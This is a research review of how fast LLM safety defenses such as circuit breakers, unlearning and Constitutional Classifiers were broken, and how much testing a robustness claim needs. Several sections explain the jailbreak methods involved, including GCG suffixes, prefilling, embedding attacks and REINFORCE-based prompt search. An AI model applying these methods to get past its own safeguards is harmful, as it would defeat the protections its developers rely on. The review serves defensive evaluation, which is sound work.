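# How Quickly New Language-Model Safety Defenses Were Broken, 2023–2025, and How Much Testing Should Precede a Claim That One Works

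## What a language-model safeguard promises, and what counts as breaking it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, some of which explains how to make weapons, write malicious software or defraud people. A model fresh from this training will often give such instructions to anyone who asks. A safeguard, or defense, is a change to the model, or a component around it, meant to stop harmful outputs even when someone tries to obtain them. By 2023 the public chatbots already refused many plainly worded harmful requests, but more determined users were harder to stop. Over the next two years researchers published a series of safeguards against such users, and other researchers defeated several of them soon after release.

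The basic safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. People wrote the early ones by hand, often giving the model a role or a fictional scene in which the forbidden answer seemed to belong. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions, so an attacker has to find it only once.

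Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge inside the model, and several newer defenses try to address this. Some change the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which it converts text during processing. Circuit breakers, for instance, push the representations of harmful answers away from their original form. Unlearning is training intended to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Tamper-resistant safeguards have a harder goal, because they are meant to keep working even after an attacker retrains the model. A filter is a separate classifier that checks the input or output and blocks what it classifies as unsafe, leaving the model itself unchanged. Any of these defenses can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

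### What the attacker can reach

Whether a defense holds depends on what the attacker can see, change and spend, which together make up the threat model. The most important part is access to the model. Someone with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a chatbot can. White-box access adds a view of the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Weight access also lets the attacker retrain the model by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all of these kinds of access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide black-box access further by whether the attacker sees only the finished text or also the probabilities the model used to generate it.

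A filter on a model's answers shows how much the level matters. Suppose a company offers a model through a website and runs every answer past a classifier. A customer who wants a harmful answer has to get it past the classifier, which may be very hard if the classifier is good. But if the company also publishes the model's weights, the same customer can run the model at home without the classifier, so even an accurate classifier offers no protection.

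An attack developed with one level of access can also work at another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to a forbidden request and uses the model's gradients to improve it. GCG swaps tokens (words or pieces of words) in the suffix until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The search needs white-box access, but suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots that the researchers could use only as customers, though success rates were very uneven.

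A break is a public demonstration that a defense fails at what its authors claimed, using a kind of access that they claimed to cover or tested. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written for research on image classifiers, say that an attack outside the stated threat model is useful research but "is not a break of the defense". By that rule, a person who runs the model at home without the filter has not broken the defense if the company claimed only to protect its website. Authors could abuse the rule by defining the threat model so narrowly that it excludes every realistic attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and send it queries.

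### Attack success rate

Most claims about safeguards come down to one figure, the attack success rate. It is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated grader, the grader being the model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. If a tester sends 100 harmful requests and the grader marks 4 of the answers as harmful, the rate is 4%. In symbols,

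$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt the attacker sends, $f(x_i)$ the model's answer, $y_i$ the harmful behavior sought, and $c$ the grader, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is a slight generalization of the formula in Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a public benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors with a standard procedure for testing attacks and defenses against each other. Every symbol on the right is a choice that somebody made, and each choice can move the result a good deal.

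In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) tested 100 requests from two public lists using the same nine families of attack, the same model and the same grader. The model did not refuse 58.1% of the time on requests from one list and 42.8% on requests from the other. Non-refusal is a looser measure than attack success because it also counts evasive answers. Adjusting for the lists' different mixes of topics reduced the gap to 11.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

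The number of tries per request can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Suppose each of the 100 requests has an independent 4% chance of success on every try. After $k$ tries the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-0.04)^k$, which is about 56% for 20 tries. Suppose instead that four requests always succeed and the other 96 never do. The success rate is then 4% after one try or 20. A test with a single try per request gives about 4% in both cases, although the first model is far less safe against a patient attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar pattern when they raised the randomness of a model's word choice. The average one-try rate stayed mostly flat, while the chances for individual requests spread out widely. Extra tries can also change whether a defense appears to work. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting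 the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of one white-box attack from 51.7% to 100% by collecting 20 answers per request during the attack.

The measured attack success rate also depends on how answers are graded, and early papers often graded them poorly. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This rule counts gibberish as a success and a full set of instructions that opens with an apology as a failure. The length at which the tester cuts off the answer matters too, since a longer answer has more room for a stock phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the rate by up to 30%.

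Language models have since taken over much of the grading, and they disagree widely. Bin Safi gave eight graders the same 900 answers and the same instructions. The lowest found 1.0% of the answers harmful and the highest 24.8%. Three small models, popular with researchers because they are inexpensive to run on a single machine, differed most from the rest. When an answer contained harmful instructions inside a story, they mostly labeled it evasive. On a second set of 900 answers, one of them found no harmful answers but still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of the items, because most of the items were easy refusals. Without the three small graders, the highest figure was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of answers. The study is a single-author preprint and does not establish which graders are right, though a small sample of human labels was closer to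 the graders that reported more harm.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) uses human labels for all 596 of its answers, which come from HarmBench's validation set. A classifier trained for the purpose caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models used as graders caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A defense tested with the weakest of these graders would look excellent even if it blocked nothing.

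So attack success rates from two different papers are seldom comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues point out, by analogy, that nobody would call a new treatment better because its patients' two-year survival rate was higher than the three-year rate for patients on the old one. A low attack success rate means little unless the paper also states which requests were tested, how many tries were allowed and what grader was used.

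### Static tests and adaptive attacks

The choice of attack tends to matter more than the other choices. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defense, typically a published collection of old jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defense. GCG with its default settings takes a lot of computation, but it is not adaptive unless someone has adjusted it to the defense.

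The difference is easiest to see in an older field, image classification, where programs label what a picture shows. An attacker can change a picture, often too slightly to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested a defense that trained the classifier to recognize and reject them. It detected 98.5% of adversarial examples built against the unprotected classifier. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the protected classifier, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the defense against an attacker who does not know it exists.

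The second figure is the one that counts because attackers can choose their method. If nine methods fail and the tenth works, an attacker will use the tenth, so the average over all ten doesn't describe what happens in practice. Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. Someone who searches for the failure on purpose faces quite different odds. Defenders can't count on secrecy either, because designs leak and people can probe a system from outside. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows how a defense works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful method is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed.

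Most people who try to misuse a chatbot are not experts, so a defense that stops only casual attempts still does some good. Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks, call filters useful but limited. But the claim that a defense stops unsophisticated attempts is weaker than the claim that it is robust, and it can become false once someone posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy.

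### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers went through this cycle before language-model safeguards existed, and three studies mark its course.

| Study | Defenses examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detection methods | All ten evaded |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Nine defenses accepted at one conference | Six circumvented fully, one partly |
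| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defenses from three conferences | All thirteen circumvented |

In 2017 the problem was mostly that nobody had tried to break the detection methods. Six of the ten did much worse than believed even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. The best of the ten, which added randomness to the network, forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger on one set of images, but the changes were still too small to see.

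By 2018 researchers were testing their defenses against stronger attacks, but many of the defenses worked by spoiling the gradients that those attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues found this in seven of the nine defenses they studied. One of the seven resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a more thorough one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that averaged over the random changes, and accuracy fell to zero. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the more modest claims made for them held up. This study comes closest to giving a fair failure rate, because it covered every defense at the conference that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof.

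Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though almost all defenses were by then being tested with adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and near zero in 2017. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the field. Researchers testing their own defenses had commonly reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without asking what the new one changed. Stronger tests required no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that still no defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

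These failures led to a standard for testing defenses. Authors should state a precise threat model and make a claim specific enough for others to refute. Once the defense is final, they should attack it themselves with full knowledge of how it works, and repeat the attack if they change the defense. They should release the code and the trained model, and report how much the defense worsens performance in ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues add checks on the attack itself. A white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is faulty, since it has more information, and so is an attack that gains nothing from a larger budget. Results should count the best attack on each input, so if three attacks each succeed on a different 10 of 100 inputs, the attacker's success rate is 30%, not 10%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a useless defense could satisfy every item on their checklist.

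Most of this carries over to language models, but two things that made image research easier do not. Image researchers usually limited the attacker to small changes in a given picture, whereas a person typing to a chatbot can write anything. Image researchers also had algorithms that used little compute and found adversarial examples better than any human could. According to Nasr and colleagues, automated prompt search is slow and uses a lot of compute, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely beat it. A tester who runs GCG against a new safeguard and finds nothing learns rather little about what such a person would find.

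## Which defenses broke, and how soon

No study of language-model defenses seems to match the one by Athalye and colleagues, who attacked every image-classifier defense of a certain type at one conference. The evidence on language models consists mostly of individual cases. The table below dates nine of the best known and lists each defense's first public failure, which is not always a break in the strict sense. A question mark means the entry is unconfirmed.

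A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds very improbable, such as the strings of odd tokens that GCG produces. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles a model's internal representations on hazardous topics. Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier from Meta, flags suspicious prompts. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it. SEAM is meant to make a model lose its general abilities when someone retrains it on harmful data. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules.

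| Defense | Paper | Code, weights or demo | First public failure | Time from paper | Time from release | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filters | Sept 2023? | None needed | Oct 2023? | About a month? | Same | White-box? |
| "Who's Harry Potter" unlearning | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Feb 2024, perhaps earlier | 4 months | 4 months | White-box |
| RMU | Mar 2024? | Unknown | In the original paper | None | None | Weights |
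| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 2024 | 15 July 2024 | 5–6 weeks | Days | White-box |
| Cygnet | June 2024 | 16 July 2024 | 17 July 2024, by report | About 6 weeks | A day | Black-box |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | None? | July 2024? | July 2024? | – | Days? | Black-box? |
| TAR | Aug 2024 | Unknown | Dec 2024 | 4 months | Unknown | Weights |
| Constitutional Classifiers demo | By 4 Feb 2025 | 3 Feb 2025 | By 9 Feb 2025 | About a week | 6 days | Black-box |
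| SEAM | May 2025 | Unknown | May 2026 | A year | Unknown | Weights |

### Where to start the clock

How long the circuit-breaker defense lasted depends on the starting date. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) appeared in early June and claimed that the method worked "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". Outsiders had no official model to attack until July, when Gray Swan, the company behind the method, published its code and models. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong on 15 July, described that release as a few days old and already included a white-box attack that "breaks the model easily". The paper's claim therefore stood unchallenged for five to six weeks, but the few days after the release are a better guide to how long the defense resisted people who could actually attack it.

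The post was an informal first look, and a commenter objected that one of its tests used a single request. Schwinn and Geisler reported their 100% success rate about a week later. Even if dated from their report, the break came within two or three weeks of the release.

The interval for Cygnet is even shorter, but the evidence for it is thin. Gray Swan built Cygnet on Meta's Llama 3 and tuned it for safety, using circuit breakers among other things. Gray Swan (2024) announced on 16 July that anyone could try it free on the web. A commenter under the LessWrong post wrote that someone had jailbroken it in three hours, and linked to a post on X by the account elder_plinius. The X post's ID encodes its time of posting, which dates the public claim of a jailbreak to the evening of 17 July (UTC), one day after the announcement. The three hours are the commenter's figure, and may refer to the time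 the attacker spent rather than the time since launch.

Well before the public demo of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected Claude model answer ten prohibited questions, according to The Decoder (2025). The prize money was $15,000, and nobody got past all the safeguards. The public demo opened on 3 February 2025, and within six days one participant had passed all eight levels.

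The filters lasted at least two months in the earlier test and less than a week in the demo, but the two groups of participants did similar amounts of work. Demo participants put in an estimated 3,700 hours by 9 February, or about 600 hours a day, compared with about 50 a day in the earlier test. The earlier version of the filters also flagged too many harmless requests, which probably made it harder to get past.

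The date a defense was broken can be uncertain too. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich claimed to have effectively erased a model's ability to recall the Harry Potter books. The paper linked to the finished model, so anyone could test it from the first day. In February 2024, *Soft Prompt Threats* recovered answers about the books by feeding the model optimized vectors in place of ordinary text. *The Boy Who Survived* re-tested the same model in March and described the removal as "harder than reported" in its subtitle.

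The defense may have broken earlier. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, found that the model could still output related copyrighted content. Their paper first appeared in October 2023, the same month as the model, but the finding is in a version from March 2024, and they may have added it after the first posting. Four months is therefore the safe figure, though the true one could be weeks.

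### Weeks, months or a year

Circuit breakers, Cygnet and the Anthropic demo were broken roughly within weeks, but that timescale doesn't fit the defenses meant to survive retraining. The published critique of TAR came about four months after the paper. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM in May 2025, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reported a bypass a year later. RMU has no meaningful interval, because its own developers reported that fine-tuning (brief further training) reversed it. Nasr and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 in which others attacked unlearning more broadly.

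Whether Kuo and colleagues broke SEAM depends on how one reads the original claim. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and retrains it on harmful data. Kuo and colleagues also had the weights, but instead of retraining the model, they edited the weights to suppress refusal or supplied the opening words of the answer. They argue that both attacks fall within the threat model for open-weight safeguards, and that an attacker would probably try such low-effort methods first. That seems right for practical security, but Wang and colleagues claimed resistance to harmful retraining, and these two attacks do not refute that claim. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own SEAM models, on different data from the original, so their result applies to the method more than to any model its developers made.

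Under the strict definition of a break, and leaving aside the three defenses with unconfirmed dates, only three defenses clearly failed to do what their papers claimed: "Who's Harry Potter" (four months after its paper), circuit breakers (five to six weeks) and TAR (four months). Gray Swan claimed that Cygnet was significantly more resilient than existing models, and one successful jailbreak doesn't refute that comparison. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, and as of 9 February, with a day of the demo left, no participant had found one.

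The defenses that broke fastest were also easy to test. Anyone with a browser could attack Cygnet or the Anthropic demo and announce a success in a social media post. Testing TAR or SEAM means obtaining or training a protected model, running attacks under several settings and, usually, writing a paper. The interval before a reported break therefore includes the time it takes for someone capable to take an interest, do the work and write it up.

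The attack itself can take up only a small part of the time between a defense's publication and its break. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes breaking an image-classifier defense two and a half hours after first inspecting the code, and calls this "not an atypical amount of time". The defense's developers had supplied the code. If they had supplied it a year later, the break might have come a year later too, even though the defense would have been no stronger.

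Defenses continued to fail quickly after 2025. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) reported that the restriction meant to stop the model from creating cyberattacks lasted only days. His brief notice gives little basis for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that users can sometimes jailbreak the company's classifiers. Anthropic therefore has the classifiers block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports breaking another defense based on internal representations and offers a rebuilt version.

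### Missing survivals and missing breaks

The table includes only defenses that failed in some way, so the average interval is a poor estimate of how long a typical defense lasts. If researchers published 100 defenses, and other people attacked only the ten most famous and broke them all within a month, anyone reading the literature would find ten quick breaks and no information about the other ninety. Those ninety might be stronger or weaker than the famous ten.

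The closest thing to a census of defenses covers image classifiers. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search of almost all of 612,495 preprints posted over ten years and found 1,652 that might concern defenses against adversarial examples. By hand, they narrowed these to 211 that certainly did, had public code and differed enough from one another to need separate attacks. They could run the defenses from only 46. They could not get most of the rest running after a few hours of effort because of outdated software or missing documentation, which does not mean that the research was wrong.

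According to the same paper, later analysis showed over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Even if all of them were among the 211 distinct defenses, about 85% of the 211 would not be on the list of known failures. Those defenses can't be counted as having survived attack, because an outsider who can't get a defense to run in an afternoon will often move on to another, leaving the first one's published figures unchallenged.

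Work on backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training) has a similar gap. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) surveyed backdoor defenses published from 2018 to 2025. It found that the literature was growing rapidly, reported results were incomplete, and there was no common framework for testing robustness thoroughly.

Publication incentives add to the problem. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. The imbalance is mild overall, at 1.24 to 1, but reaches 2.1 to 1 in specialist security venues. The count covers many topics besides language models, and it doesn't measure how often defenses fail, since many attack papers don't target a published defense.

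Zhang's more relevant argument here is that attacks and defenses face different standards of proof. An attack paper can succeed by beating one version of one model under favorable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defense to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. A researcher who attacks a defense for a month without success has shown only that one attempt failed, which is hard to publish. Zhang also points out that companies have reasons to keep effective defenses secret, while outsiders publish the flaws they find. The public literature may therefore understate how well some deployed defenses work.

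Breaks also go unpublished. Carlini and colleagues observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to identify a new kind of failure and use it against eight or more defenses. A little-known defense with an ordinary flaw may never get even an informal write-up. This doesn't really contradict Zhang, because the breaks that are easy to publish are those that use a new attack or defeat a famous defense.

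The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues bypassed give a somewhat better idea of the failure rate, because the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of techniques. The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. The twelve were well-known defenses, not a random sample of published ones. If they had been a random sample, twelve failures out of twelve would imply with 95% confidence that at least 78% of published defenses would fail the same way. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing resources, because they wanted to know whether each defense worked at all, so their results don't show how long a less well-equipped attacker would need.

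A few defenses have held up against outsiders, at least in part. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers withstood 3,000 hours of paid attempts to break it. On most of their tests, Kuo and colleagues found TAR much harder than SEAM to defeat without retraining the model, although earlier critics had already defeated TAR by retraining. Neither result shows that a defense is safe against everyone, but both show that outside attacks sometimes fail, which a list of only successful breaks would hide.

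### What to expect of a new defense

If a new paper reports an attack success rate near zero and nothing else is known about the defense, that figure will probably not hold up against a capable attacker who adapts to the defense and has the access that the paper claims to cover. The fairest estimate of how often this happens still comes from image classifiers, where seven of nine defenses failed fully or partly. The failure rate in the language-model evidence is higher, but selection accounts for some of the difference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, describes remaining vulnerability to adaptive attacks as "the recurring observation" across the types of jailbreak defense it compares. A three-in-four chance of failure is a reasonable starting estimate, perhaps somewhat higher for a defense whose authors tested it only with old jailbreaks.

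When a defense will be broken is much harder to predict, and depends on how much publicity it gets and how easy it is to test, as well as how strong it is. A well-known company that opens a demo to the public should expect someone to get a prohibited answer within days. A method that outsiders can test only by training models more typically lasts several months to a year. An obscure defense may never face a published attack, so two years without one is weak evidence that it works unless somebody can say who tried to break it, with what access and for how long.

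These waits may also get shorter as attackers automate more of the work. In early 2025, the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tested had a 21% success rate against real defense code, and models have improved a great deal since. An obscure defense would lose some of its protection if trying to break it took almost no effort.

How much a failure matters depends on what the developers claimed. Unlearning that leaves the knowledge recoverable has failed at its purpose, even if recovering it takes some skill. A filter that forces attackers to work for thousands of hours may be worth having even if one eventually gets through. Before seeing any test, a reader can reasonably be readier to believe developers who claim only to have made an attack harder than those who claim to have made it impossible.

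## Testing defenses that alter internal representations: circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) claimed that their method could stop a model from producing harmful text whatever prompt it receives. The lead author, Andy Zou, had also led the work on GCG, so the group knew attacks well, and it tested the defense against nine of them. The defense still failed soon after its release because those nine attacks were weaker than they looked.

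### How representation rerouting works

Refusal training leaves the model able to write a harmful answer, so an attacker who bypasses the refusal gets the answer. Zou and colleagues wanted to disrupt the model's ability to write it. Their main method, representation rerouting, changes the model's internal representations of harmful text so that the model can no longer use them to continue that text.

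Training uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The researchers removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench's requests, so that the model would not train on the material used to test it. Llama-3, one of the two models they protected, already refused many harmful requests. Those refusals would have hidden the representations the researchers wanted to change, so they deleted the requests and kept only the harmful answers. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before: ordinary instructional conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, extra examples of correct refusals.

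At each training step, a frozen copy of the original model and the copy under training read the same text. On harmful text, training lowers the rerouting loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\,h_{\text{new}}(x_s)\big)\Big),$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful example and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the two copies' representations of it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the loss takes only the positive part, it reaches zero once the old and new representations are at right angles, and training then stops pushing them apart.

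On text from the retain set, training lowers the retain loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\big\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2,$$

which is the plain distance between the two representations. It is zero if the model has not changed at all on that text. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that shift during training:

$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\mathcal{L}_s+c_r\mathcal{L}_r,\qquad c_s=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

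Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps and $\alpha$ a constant. For Llama-3 the researchers set $\alpha$ to 10 and trained for 150 steps, so the weights on rerouting and retention start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5. Early steps disrupt the model's harmful representations with little penalty for side effects, and later steps repair the damage to ordinary representations. The method compares representations at layers 10 and 20, and a full run took 20 minutes on a single GPU.

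Rerouting grew out of RMU, an unlearning method that pushes representations toward one fixed random direction. Zou and colleagues tried a similar loss for circuit breakers, but training failed to converge. Moving each harmful representation away from its original form worked better.

The researchers called the method "attack-agnostic". People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, but the range of harmful answers is much smaller. Adversarial training, in which a model trains on known attacks, has to keep up with new phrasings. Rerouting instead targets the representations behind harmful answers, which the researchers held do not depend on the attack used. They also pointed out that a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control throughout, and the defense has another chance to interrupt at every token.

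It is doubtful that the representation stays the same whatever the attack. Training alters the representations that a particular set of harmful examples produces, but an unusual input might lead the model to the same answer through representations that training never altered. The paper's own experiments gave some reason to worry about this. When the researchers trained on one category of harm and tested on another, the protection depended largely on how similar the categories were.

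### The original results

Zou and colleagues measured attack success on HarmBench with no attack and with each of nine attacks. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for five of these ten conditions and the average over all ten.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Cygnet | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
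| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Average of all ten | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

In PAIR, one language model writes and refines prompts for another, to which it has only black-box access. A prefilling attack supplies the opening words of the answer and lets the model continue. The input-embedding attack targets a model's first step, which converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone who runs the model can feed it embeddings that correspond to no text, adjusting them using gradients until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

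With circuit breakers, average attack success on Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. For Cygnet, which combined them with other methods, it was 0.8%, all from the embedding attack. The defense seemed to affect ordinary use only slightly. Llama-3's score on a standard test of chat ability went from 8.05 to 8.00, and it refused 6.2% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%. The researchers limited their claim to single-turn conversations, which excludes attackers who work up to a request over several messages. They also chose the training settings based on results on static attack cases.

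The embedding attack mattered most to the larger claim, because a model that resists an attacker who can feed it any embeddings should also resist typed prompts. Zou and colleagues called this access unrealistically strong, but they also presented it as a proxy for the worst an attacker could do and cited the results as evidence of robustness.

### The re-test through the input embeddings

Schwinn and Geisler doubted the embedding results because earlier research on other kinds of model suggested that unrestricted attacks like these should succeed every time. They took the published code, models and scoring script and changed three things about the attack.

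Schwinn and Geisler first changed the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the embeddings. The original attack used ordinary gradient descent, whose steps grow and shrink with the gradient, and its success depended heavily on the step-size setting. They replaced it with signed gradient descent, which takes only the direction from the gradient and moves every number by the same amount. They also started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of the letter x. With the original starting point, the models would produce the desired opening and then keep writing x's. The two changes raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral, without extra computation.

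The last change, the repeated sampling mentioned earlier, collected one answer every five steps and raised the attack's success rate to 100% on both models. The researchers had not tuned any settings, and they used the first new starting sentence they tried.

Taking 20 answers also gives the grader 20 chances to make a mistake, so Schwinn and Geisler checked some by hand. They found one answer that the grader had wrongly marked harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 answers the grader had marked harmless, three were harmful. Grading errors therefore don't explain the result.

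Despite its 100% success rate, this attack has limited practical reach because people who use a chatbot through a website cannot feed it embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler call such access unrealistic for closed models. Their attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not unique to this defense. They measured how often the attack succeeded but not how much effort it took, so it is unclear whether the protected models took longer to defeat. They recommend the attack mainly as a sanity check and advise caution about any report of high robustness against it.

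The caveats matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can feed it embeddings. Circuit breakers at most delayed attackers who did this.

### Attacks with ordinary text

A company that keeps its model on its own servers needs to know whether typed text can get past the defense. In the original test, GCG succeeded only 2.5% of the time on Llama-3, which suggested that typed text rarely would. But GCG and the embedding attack both try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed, agreeable phrase. A defense could stop attacks that rely on that phrase without being robust in general.

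The LessWrong post by mikes, published in full on the website of Confirm Labs, tested this idea. The optimized attacks in the original evaluation did rely on forcing such a phrase, but the post overstates the point by saying that every attack did, since hand-written and translated prompts have no target phrase. When the critics aimed the search at an opening that went straight into the substance of the answer, the attack worked, and they reported a "moderate vulnerability". They found a more serious one by searching for a prompt that makes the model's internal activations resemble those of a version trained to be harmful. This attack still produces an ordinary text prompt, and it worked even when the prompt had to read fluently.

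The commenter who objected to the single-request test added that the critics had chosen the alternative opening on that same request, so the result shows little about the average case. The commenter cared more about how much work an attacker had to do, and thought it would be a very strong result for the defense if circuit breakers forced an attacker to run GCG four times as often for each success and pick an opening by hand every time. One of the critics answered that a working opening had been very easy to find, as it was only the fourth they tried, though a single example can't establish how much work an attack takes. The critic also called circuit breakers a major step forward.

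Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran the systematic version of the experiment. They kept GCG's search largely as it was and changed what it searches for. Standard GCG looks for the prompt $\tilde{x}$ that maximizes the probability of one fixed opening,

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ P\big(y_{\text{fixed}}\mid \tilde{x}\big),$$

and a model can begin with that opening and then continue harmlessly. In one of their examples, the search had raised the chance of the agreeable opening above 60%, and the model still gave a harmless answer. Their replacement is

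$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\big[R(y)\big],$$

where $R(y)$ is a grader's score for how harmful the answer $y$ is. The search now aims for any harmful answer that this particular model is inclined to give. To estimate the average, the attack takes up to four answers at each step, including the model's most likely answer, a random one and any harmful one it has already found. It then changes the prompt so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

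On the 200 standard HarmBench requests, success against Llama-3 with circuit breakers rose from 2% with the fixed opening to 23% with the new objective. The 2% is close to the original 2.5%, so Zou and colleagues had measured GCG correctly, and the low figure resulted from GCG's objective. When Geisler and colleagues started the search from harmful answers already obtained from the unprotected model, success reached 50%, but this figure covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against that model. Their abstract's increase from 2% to 50% therefore compares different sets of requests. In a separate experiment, where both objectives used openings chosen to suit the model, the old one reached 14% and the new one 50%. This supports the critics' point about alternative openings but suggests that they had found only part of the problem.

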